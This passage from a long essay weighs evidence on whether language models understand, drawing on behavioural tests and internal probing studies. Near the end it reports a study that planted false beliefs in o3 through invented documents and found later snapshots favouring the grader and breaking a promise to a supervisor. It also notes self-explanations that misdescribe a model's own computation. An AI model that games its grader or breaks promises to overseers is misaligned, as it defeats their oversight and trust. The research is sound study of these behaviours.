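Changing a few details still leaves a problem that resembles thousands in the training text. Zhang instead changed a law of physics. In our world, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), so a steady push makes a cart go faster and faster. In Zhang's imaginary world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv). A push of 10 units immediately gives a cart with a mass of 2 a speed of 5, which stays constant until the push ends and the cart instantly stops. Under F = ma, the same push would bring the cart to a speed of 5 after one second and 10 after two, and the cart would keep moving after the push ended if nothing slowed it down. A model that uses textbook physics will make the wrong predictions about Zhang's world.

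The models never saw the equation. They read twelve everyday descriptions, such as one of a block that moves at its full pace the instant someone starts to pull it. They then had to do four things:

- find a set of rules that explained the descriptions, without using words such as "velocity" or "friction"
- restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to apply
- predict what would happen in new situations
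- review their own work for mistakes

Each stage took place in a fresh session that carried over only the model's earlier answers. Two AI models judged the results, and if they disagreed too often, a person settled the disagreements. To pass a trial, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and at a separate check of how well the rules were organised. The table shows how many of its five trials each model passed.

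| Model | Finding rules | Restating rules | Predicting | Organisation | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Claude found the right rules every time, but twice it dropped or distorted one when restating them. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini usually failed at the first stage, where Zhang reports that it reintroduced F = ma.

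On an ability-based account, GPT-5.5 understood this world in every trial. Its rules passed in only six of fifteen, but an untidy list of rules is mainly a fault of exposition. Gemini's results are odder, because its predictions were right in four trials, and in three of those it had started from rules that failed the first stage. If it had really been calculating with F = ma, those three predictions should have been wrong. But the judges failed any set of rules that missed one of six conditions, so some of Gemini's may have been mostly right.

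The same three models failed all fifteen trials in another of Zhang's worlds, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. They almost always predicted correctly whether something would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. One would expect this pattern from a partial grasp of the new law combined with strong habits from the old one. Unlike Ryle's map-reading soldier, who can recognise and correct his errors, the models were also poor at noticing their own. In six trials in the F = mv world, a model made a mistake in one of the first three stages, and in five of those trials its review found no mistake.

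### Languages with no examples to copy

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues reported a similar experiment with invented languages. They wrote rules that work against the patterns of ordinary text, described them in English and gave no examples of correct output. A model that only continued familiar patterns should therefore have drifted back into normal English or repeated odd symbols from the prompt. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without written-out reasoning. Each of the five setups produced 50 outputs per rule.

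The first set of tasks used letter pairs that hardly ever occur in English, such as "qw" and "jx". One prompt asked for a story of about twenty sentences. Another listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. A third presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed what they had just read, they would have used the rare pairs about equally often after the second and third prompts. The table gives the median share of each story's letter pairs that were on the rare list, after the researchers removed any text surrounding the story.

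| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, with the pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Showing the models the list had a small effect, and telling them to use it had a far larger one. The exception was Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, which used hardly any rare pairs under any prompt.

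In the second set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw", as in "The baker sold singqw the bread." Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings, so a model following familiar patterns would write something like "sold buyqw". When Zimmerman and colleagues also told the models that the second verb should be unrelated to the first, all five chose less closely related pairs, though they didn't always mark the verbs correctly.

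The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems, with about fifteen rules to apply at once. In one system, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but this is a fairly easy standard to meet, since an answer made of scraps from the prompt might also meet it. Some models occasionally produced exactly the right translation, which is more impressive.

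In a second translation task, the models could not copy from the prompt, because the correct answer shared no characters with it. For instance, "two" in the prompt had to become "2" in the answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.06. OLMo and Llama scored 0. So most of the models did badly once they could no longer use familiar forms in familiar ways, but Qwen still followed many of the rules.

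Zimmerman and colleagues reject as false the strong version of the stochastic parrot argument, on which everything a language model does comes from superficial regularities, such as which symbols tend to follow which. One clear counterexample refutes a claim about everything a model does, so it doesn't matter that the models often failed. The researchers also searched large collections of training text for phrases from their tasks and found almost none, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers.

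They don't claim that the models reason or understand as people do, or that the experiment shows what kind of representation the models use. They accept that one could still call the results pattern matching if a pattern can be as abstract as "reverse the tenses". But pattern matching in that broad sense is not a reason to deny understanding, since people who follow a grammar rule do it too.

### What a character knows

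Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs by telling them a story. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the ball, a child who keeps track of what Sally knows will say the basket, while one who just reports where the ball is will say the box. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass many such tests. Tomer Ullman replied that GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers after small changes, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see inside. By 2024 other researchers were finding that models often matched or beat people on the standard tests.

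A more recent test asks what a character will do instead of asking directly what the character believes. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, condensed 500 stories that people had published online. Each condensed story includes a fact that a character can't know. If the original had nothing suitable, an AI model added one. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the dog stops out of his sight beside an injured person. The model being tested has to choose whether Mark will look for his dog or call for help. A model that uses every fact in the story, including the one Mark can't know, will wrongly choose the call.

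Two people each answered 50 questions and got 92% right. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, got 69%, GPT-5.4 got 61%, and GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what each character knew. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%.

Yang and colleagues infer that the models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. The improvement suggests a milder conclusion for the best models, because an instruction to consider what Mark knows doesn't explain how to work it out. These models could apparently do much of the reasoning but often didn't do it unless prompted. That is still a serious weakness in a system that deals with people, who rarely say when their knowledge matters. Hans differed from these models because no reminder would have enabled him to add.

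### The moving goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that critics move the goalposts. A critic says that a machine would need understanding to do some task, then decides that it doesn't once a machine does the task. If critics can always do this, no result could change their minds. Critics usually reply that each success revealed a weakness in the test. Hans passed many tests before Pfungst found a good one, and people don't regard Pfungst's better test as moving the goalposts.

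The Winograd challenge gives some support to both sides. Hofstadter had predicted that a pass would show little, so he did not change his standard when systems trained on text passed. But Levesque and colleagues had called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could settle who feared violence in Winograd's original sentence about a town council and some demonstrators. After the systems passed, two of the three changed their minds about the test rather than the machines. That may have been right, but it needed evidence, such as Porada's, that those systems failed elsewhere.

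ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, in which players have to discover the rules and goals for themselves. People could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. That November, ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The 100% score is harder to interpret than the 70.3% score, because the adapted setup may have removed an obstacle unrelated to reasoning, or it may have supplied part of the solution. If it supplied part of the solution, the credit belongs to the model and the setup together.

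Anyone who took the March scores as evidence that models couldn't work out unfamiliar rules should take the November scores as evidence that at least one model now can. Failing a test can't count against understanding unless passing it counts at least a little in favour. A critic can still answer that the model found a shortcut, but then has to say what the shortcut might be and propose a puzzle on which that shortcut would fail, as Pfungst did for Hans and Zimmerman and colleagues did for the parrot argument. Without those details, the claim that there must be some trick can't be tested.

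### Judging people by the same standard

Arguments from altered problems usually assume that people who understand something wouldn't be misled by an irrelevant change. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this with 142 people and 46 language models. The participants completed short descriptions of everyday events by choosing between two endings. Nearly everyone knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on. But when the soup was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, many people didn't choose "colder".

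People averaged 71% overall, against 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. People were also more accurate when asked whether a distant city was still north of Ali after Ali turned around than when asked the same about a nearby painting, although turning around changes neither answer. Many of the models did poorly on the same kinds of question. To check whether the human errors were just lapses of attention, Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of 70 people some of the questions again. These people tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them.

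A few of these mistakes may be sensible readings of a strange story, since people rarely mention turning on a stove unless they want to heat something. If so, examiners should make the same allowance for models' answers that subtract the small kiwis or have Mark call for help. People also have something like potemkins. Lupyan had earlier found that people who could explain the difference between odd and even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd.

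When a person makes these errors, many people would say that the person understands the subject but was hurried, distracted or misled by the wording. They seldom say this about a model, although the results on Humanity's First Exam and the stories about characters' knowledge fit that explanation fairly well. An examiner can test this explanation the same way for both, by giving the candidate more time or a hint that doesn't contain the answer, and then asking a new question of the same kind.

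There can still be good reasons to worry more about a machine's mistakes than a person's. The most accurate models in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment resembled people less closely than some weaker ones did. People who work together learn where their colleagues tend to make mistakes, and they check those places. Someone who checks a model's work in the same places may miss its mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would.

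## Evidence from a model's internal workings

A machine can reach the same right answers by different processes, and an examiner who only asks questions may need to ask a great many to tell which process it uses. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Anyone who read the program would see at once that it keeps no record of the board.

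Block's machine with stored replies is meant to show that differences in internal workings matter even when behaviour is perfect, and on a model-based account these differences determine whether a system understands. A neural network is harder to interpret than a short program, because training set its internal numbers and nobody labelled them. But researchers can record everything that happens inside it, rerun it exactly, and change any part of it, which nobody can do with a brain.

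### Probing and intervention

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. *Probing* means reading a property of the input off these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The probe classifies the property as present if the score is positive. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −2, activations of 3 and 1 score 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, which means present, while activations of 1 and 2 score −2, which means absent. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones.

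A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations while the network is running and observe the output. If they alter the activations that seem to represent a fact, and the output changes to match the altered fact, the network was probably relying on that representation. This is stronger evidence than probing because it tests for causation, not just correlation.

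### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on which square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the kind used in LLMs on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost always. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that it also did so in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. Leaving out that opening had removed about a quarter of all possible games.

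Li compares the network to a crow that listens at a window while two people play and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves of its own. The players find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Finding the seeds corresponds to probing. Li's team looked for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. This left some doubt, since a complex probe may compute part of the answer itself. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues looked instead for whether each square was held by the player about to move or by the opponent. Linear probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly.

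Both teams also changed the network's representation of a disc, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is good evidence that the network kept track of the board and used it to predict moves. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely on the board less, and other researchers found that it also used narrow rules about particular squares.

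Li's team also trained a second network on championship games instead of random ones. Its predictions depended on squares all over the board, including some that had no bearing on whether the predicted move was legal. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a sign that the network grasped the position as a whole, as expert players do. But Vafa and colleagues found that this network often treated two openings differently even when they led to the same position, and that it failed immediately when they forced unexpected moves on it. The network trained on random games coped almost perfectly. So the championship network's dependence on squares all over the board may reflect habits picked up from expert play more than a better grasp of the board.

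### Two verdicts on the taxi network

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the network that learned Manhattan taxi routes. Given a start and a destination, it listed turns that were nearly always legal, but the map that Vafa and colleagues assembled from its routes included streets that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map built from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

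All this evidence came from the network's routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network's activations and found a highly accurate map. From the activations, they could identify the intersection the taxi had reached with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and the intersection a legal turn would lead to 89% of the time.

They then tested whether the network used this map. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they changed the activations to represent a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network gave the right turn for the new intersection. It never gave that turn without the change, and gave it only 8% of the time when they put in a random intersection instead.

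The network made illegal turns because it lost track of where the taxi was. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in layers of 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. Training almost never included rides that were still far from their destination after many moves. In such rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The network then gives a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. A driver with a perfect map who misjudged which corner they were on would make similar mistakes.

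This result is for a network trained on random walks through the city. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on shortest routes and on slightly varied shortest routes. The table combines Beckmann and colleagues' probing results with those of the original detour test, which sometimes replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
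|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 17.1% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Without detours, the three networks look equally good or, if anything, the first looks best, because it found the true shortest route 97% of the time while the random-walk network wandered and overshot. Probing and detours both reveal the random-walk network's advantage. It had more training data, which may explain some of that advantage, but it was no larger than the second network.

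Vafa's team was therefore right that the networks were fragile, and its conclusion that their maps were faulty still looks reasonable for the two trained on shortest routes. For the random-walk network, the team blamed the map for a fault that lay in how the network used it. On an ability-based account, getting lost still counts against that network, whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting or repairing its mistakes.

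### Orbits with and without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would arrive at Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly.

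The researchers trained the model further on some examples of forces and checked how it filled in the rest, without inspecting its activations. A system that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples, but the model's answers were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and speeds, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

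In this case, internal evidence supports the original verdict, although a network might have the right representation and fail to use it on a new task, as with the taxis. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary labels, so it had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring positions. Using probes, they found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have computed the force.

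Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added, and measured how well linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse and the force, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a network given the last 100 positions, the probes scored 0.998 on the shape and about 0.9 on the force. When a network was given only the last two positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the shape and 0.999 for the force. The high force score is less surprising than it seems, because over a short interval a planet repeats its last step with a small correction proportional to the force, so a network with only two positions has little else to compute.

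The ellipse network made the better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that scientific understanding requires finding the mechanism that produces the data, not just predicting accurately. They plausibly suggest that a network with Newton's law would predict unfamiliar cases better, but all their simulated planets orbited the same sun, so the experiment doesn't show what the force network would predict if the sun were twice as heavy. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't intervene on the network's representation of the force.

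### How networks add

Children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns, carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the next column. Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added the same numbers and found that it used parallel routes. One gave an estimate of about 92. Another produced the last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5.

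Levesque's pamphlet for adding long lists also contains a table, so the model's use of one doesn't necessarily mean it learned by rote. The model also used its entry for 6 and 9 in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, it predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

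Other networks add by trigonometry. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, with 113 hours on the clock instead of 12. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 126 goes round once and lands on 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get new sums right as well. Probes and interventions showed that it was turning each number into an angle and combining the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

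cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k sets how fast the angle goes round the circle. The correct answer always scores 1. When the angle moves slowly, neighbouring answers score almost as much, so the network adds the scores from five circles with different speeds. The table shows how two circles would work for 55 + 71, with speeds chosen for illustration.

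| Possible answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 78 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

The circles treat all numbers alike, so they rule out a function like Kripke's quus, which stops matching addition at 57. An examiner who asked only for sums would have to rule out each such function separately.

Larger models use related methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three LLMs represent numbers on a helix, a combination of circles and a straight line, and add them by rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, uses the same 28 artificial neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

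Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's account of the same work, describes an intervention that changed the sum and therefore the month. But the researchers had to push the activations to many times their natural size, so the intervention is weaker evidence about what the model normally does. Researchers still have no unified account of how LLMs do arithmetic, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

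### Asking the model how it did it

The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, and its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced the computation again in that conversation, they found that the model had instead used the same parallel routes as before.

The model learned to add by being rewarded for correct predictions, but it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they add. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a further computation, which starts from the answer it has already given. This computation need not draw on whatever produced the answer. If an explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, the transcript alone can't show whether the later computation ignored that influence or used it without mentioning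 it.

The explanation shows that the model knows the schoolbook method, and carrying the 1 is a good justification of 95, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got the answer. Turing's oral examination can therefore still test whether a candidate can defend a line of a sonnet, but the defence is poor evidence of how the candidate came to write it. This difference matters more when someone relies on a model's stated reasons for a diagnosis or for turning down a loan.

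Frank admissions of error don't help much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to match answers to authors of different ages, then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models attributed their errors to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. Yet the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) aims to train models to describe their internal workings correctly.

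People can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. When they explain a remark, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes, they give reasons and don't report neural activity. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. So a mistaken account of its own method doesn't show that a machine lacks understanding, any more than it would for a person.

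### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to replace the question of whether LLMs understand with narrower questions. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a system connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways one thing can appear. The corresponding structure inside a model is a *feature*, a pattern of activation that responds to the thing however it is presented. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

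*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting features in ways that match the facts, such as linking the bridge with San Francisco. It also includes tracking facts that change, as the Othello network does with the board. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with one procedure that generates them all. The corresponding structure in the network is a *circuit*, a part that carries out a definite computation, such as adding on a 113-hour clock.

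The scheme lets researchers say that a model understands one thing in one way without settling whether it understands in general. But an LLM runs many mechanisms at once, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general circuits. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and think it undermines trust even where researchers have found a good circuit. In one study, a model had a circuit that correctly determined whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other mechanisms that responded to the statements' plausibility sometimes overrode it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if it involved absurd claims.

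People also judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice such shortcuts and override them in favour of a few principles that explain a great deal. People at their best do this, but Studdiford and Lupyan's participants often repeated their mistakes and sometimes defended them. A mixture of methods isn't always a defect, either. Claude gets an exact sum by combining an estimate with the last digit, though neither is enough alone.

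Parallel mechanisms might also explain why GPT-4o could state a rhyme scheme and then break it. If one mechanism produces definitions and another produces poems, a correct definition is weak evidence that the poem will follow the scheme. Nobody has traced that mistake inside the model, so this is a guess.

### How far internal evidence goes

Probes can find structure that a network doesn't use, or that comes partly from the probing method. When Li's team trained probes on numbers that a random formula had produced from the moves, instead of on the network's activations, they still found traces of the Othello board's layout, though weaker ones. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections from the taxi network, but they don't claim that it uses these coordinates to navigate. Interventions reduce this worry but don't remove it. If researchers push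 a network far outside its normal range, they may learn what can control its output rather than what usually does.

Researchers also don't agree on which structure would amount to understanding. Vafa's team says a network has recovered a map only if it accepts every legal route and no illegal ones. Beckmann's team asks whether some internal structure matches the streets and guides the network's turns. The random-walk network fails the first standard and largely meets the second, and both teams could accept all the measurements. Similarly, someone could say that the ellipse network understands orbits less deeply than the force network, or that it understands their shape but not their cause. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, examining a network's internal workings can't settle which structure counts as understanding.

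Most of the detailed results also come from small networks or older models. An Othello board has 64 squares and no hidden information, so a network's ability to track it is little evidence that a current LLM keeps track of a patient's illness. The developers of many leading models don't release their internal numbers, so outside examiners can't check those models.

We usually judge whether people understand something without examining their brains. London's examiners, for example, test prospective taxi drivers by asking them to recite routes across the city. If we had to verify an internal structure before attributing understanding, hardly anyone could say with confidence that another person understood anything. It would therefore be unfair to say that a machine doesn't understand merely because nobody has found the right structure in it.

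Examiners can still have a good reason to look inside machines but not people. They have long experience of how people who recite routes correctly go on to drive, including when a street is closed. They have no such experience with a new kind of network, and three networks that all produced valid routes at least 96% of the time performed very differently when there were detours. Probing the networks would have given examiners some warning of this before any street was closed.

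## Whether behaviour can show that a machine cares

A test of understanding isn't enough to show whether a person or a machine cares. A new librarian may know exactly why the reading room bans food and still eat a sandwich over the manuscripts after the supervisor leaves. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts that it later said users wouldn't want.

### Stories in which something matters

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought a machine that cared about nothing couldn't fully understand ordinary speech. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces his best-known remark, that computers "don't give a damn", to a 1979 essay.

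Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells some of the stories on which Haugeland based his argument. In one, a friend of his kept a white rat that followed her around. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which can suggest that someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing. He thought that appreciating this required a sense of self that matters to the person who has it and that events can compromise.

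In another story, a snake kills a farmer's son who has stepped on it. The farmer cuts off its tail, and the snake bites his animals. The farmer then suggests that they are even and should be friends, but the snake answers that he can never forget the death of his son, and it can never forget the loss of its tail. Haugeland held that readers understand this only through their own involvement. He also doubted that engineers could treat such cases as a literary refinement to add later, since everyday talk may be just as sophisticated.

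The argument has been a poor predictor of performance. Haugeland's own test was whether a candidate could answer the questions that competent people can answer from reading a text. Current LLMs can usually do this with anecdotes like the one about the rat, and can explain why the owner was embarrassed. They learned about embarrassment from people's writing about it, much as the colour-blind people in Harry Collins's experiments learned to talk about colour.

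*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) had already found two gaps in a later version of the argument, in which Haugeland called the missing quality "ego involvement". First, it may be possible to understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, as a doctor who has never been seasick can understand seasickness. Second, even if simulation were necessary, a system could simulate ego involvement without having any.

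The swindler who understands a widow's loneliness is a weaker counterexample. He cares about himself, though not about her, and he may understand her because he knows what it is to want something. Everyone we know who understands something without caring about it still cares about something else. Human examples therefore can't show whether a system that cared about nothing could understand a story.

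Haugeland's defenders can also give up the prediction and keep the rest of his view. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. It rejects "additive" theories, which treat understanding as a set of cognitive abilities to which care can be added. On its "transformative" alternative, caring changes what those abilities are, so a person and an indifferent machine that gave the same explanation of the rat story would not have the same grasp of it. This position is coherent, but it doesn't predict that the machine will fail at anything, so no translation could be evidence for or against it.

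Haugeland's idea of responsibility gives examiners more to observe. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis, he called responsibility the defining feature of human intelligence. In ethics it means distinguishing what one is told to do from what one ought to do, and in science it includes abandoning a theory that doesn't fit the observations. Claude Opus 4.7 did something like abandoning a theory when events in an imaginary world contradicted F = ma and it gave up the law for that world. It may have done so because the truth mattered to it, or because training had rewarded answers that fit the evidence.

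### The honest shopkeeper

Immanuel Kant discussed in 1785 how the same behaviour can come from different motives. *Primary texts for Kantian ethics* gives his example of a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same prices as everyone else. The shopkeeper may believe that he owes them a fair price, or he may only want a reputation that brings in trade. Some motives are easy to identify. If someone unbolts a door to escape from a fire and so lets others out, nobody thinks he did it for them. The shopkeeper's motive is much harder to identify, and watching him serve another thousand regular customers wouldn't help.

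It would help to watch the shopkeeper serve a customer for whom the two motives would lead him to charge different prices. A tourist who will never return or compare prices can't affect his reputation, so a shopkeeper who cares only about trade will overcharge. If he charges the usual price, the wish for trade doesn't explain it. But he may have liked the tourist, so it would also help to watch him serve a rude one. Each case rules out some motives and leaves others, just as each new sum rules out some rivals to addition. Kant thought nobody could be certain that any act, even their own, came from duty alone.

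The designer of a very simple machine can know the answer in advance. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes building moral systems on principles from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Its example is a simulated agent that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Suppose one fair deal adds as much to the reward as three coins. The agent will then deal fairly when cheating would gain it two coins, and cheat when it would gain four. Having a fixed price for fairness doesn't settle whether the agent cares about it, because many people who do care about fairness would also give it up for enough money.

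### Setting the grader against the developer

Nobody writes down an LLM's motives in this way, so researchers have to look for cases like the tourist. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) constructed some for OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Much of o3's training was reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to satisfy the grader will behave identically to one that wants to do what the developers intend.

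The researchers, at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, therefore gave the model false beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in program code and the leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described what the two parties wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't learn what to do by imitation. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them there, or might recognise that it was being tested.

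An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When this model read that European law favoured a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A shopkeeper's fair price is ambiguous in the same way if he thinks fairness is also good for trade.

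The measure compares how often the two copies adopt a style:

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is the rate when the grader wants the style and the other party doesn't, R₂ is the rate when their preferences are reversed, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a model uses double quotes 70% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the gap is 0.85 + 1.39, or about 2.2. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The logarithms matter when the model already uses a style almost every time, because a rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point but roughly doubles the odds.

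Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of o3 from different stages of one training run. They made 36 altered copies of each snapshot, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. In pairs without the grader, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots weren't simply more responsive to whatever they had read. The increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

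The researchers also tested honesty, since nobody has to care about quotation marks. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model can't finish its work without breaking the promise. The upper part of the table shows what a model should do given each of three motives, and the lower part shows how often two of the snapshots broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
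|---|---|---|
| Cares about its promise | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Serves the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Serves the grader | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Early snapshot | 40% broken | 24% broken |
| Late snapshot | 87% broken | 9% broken |

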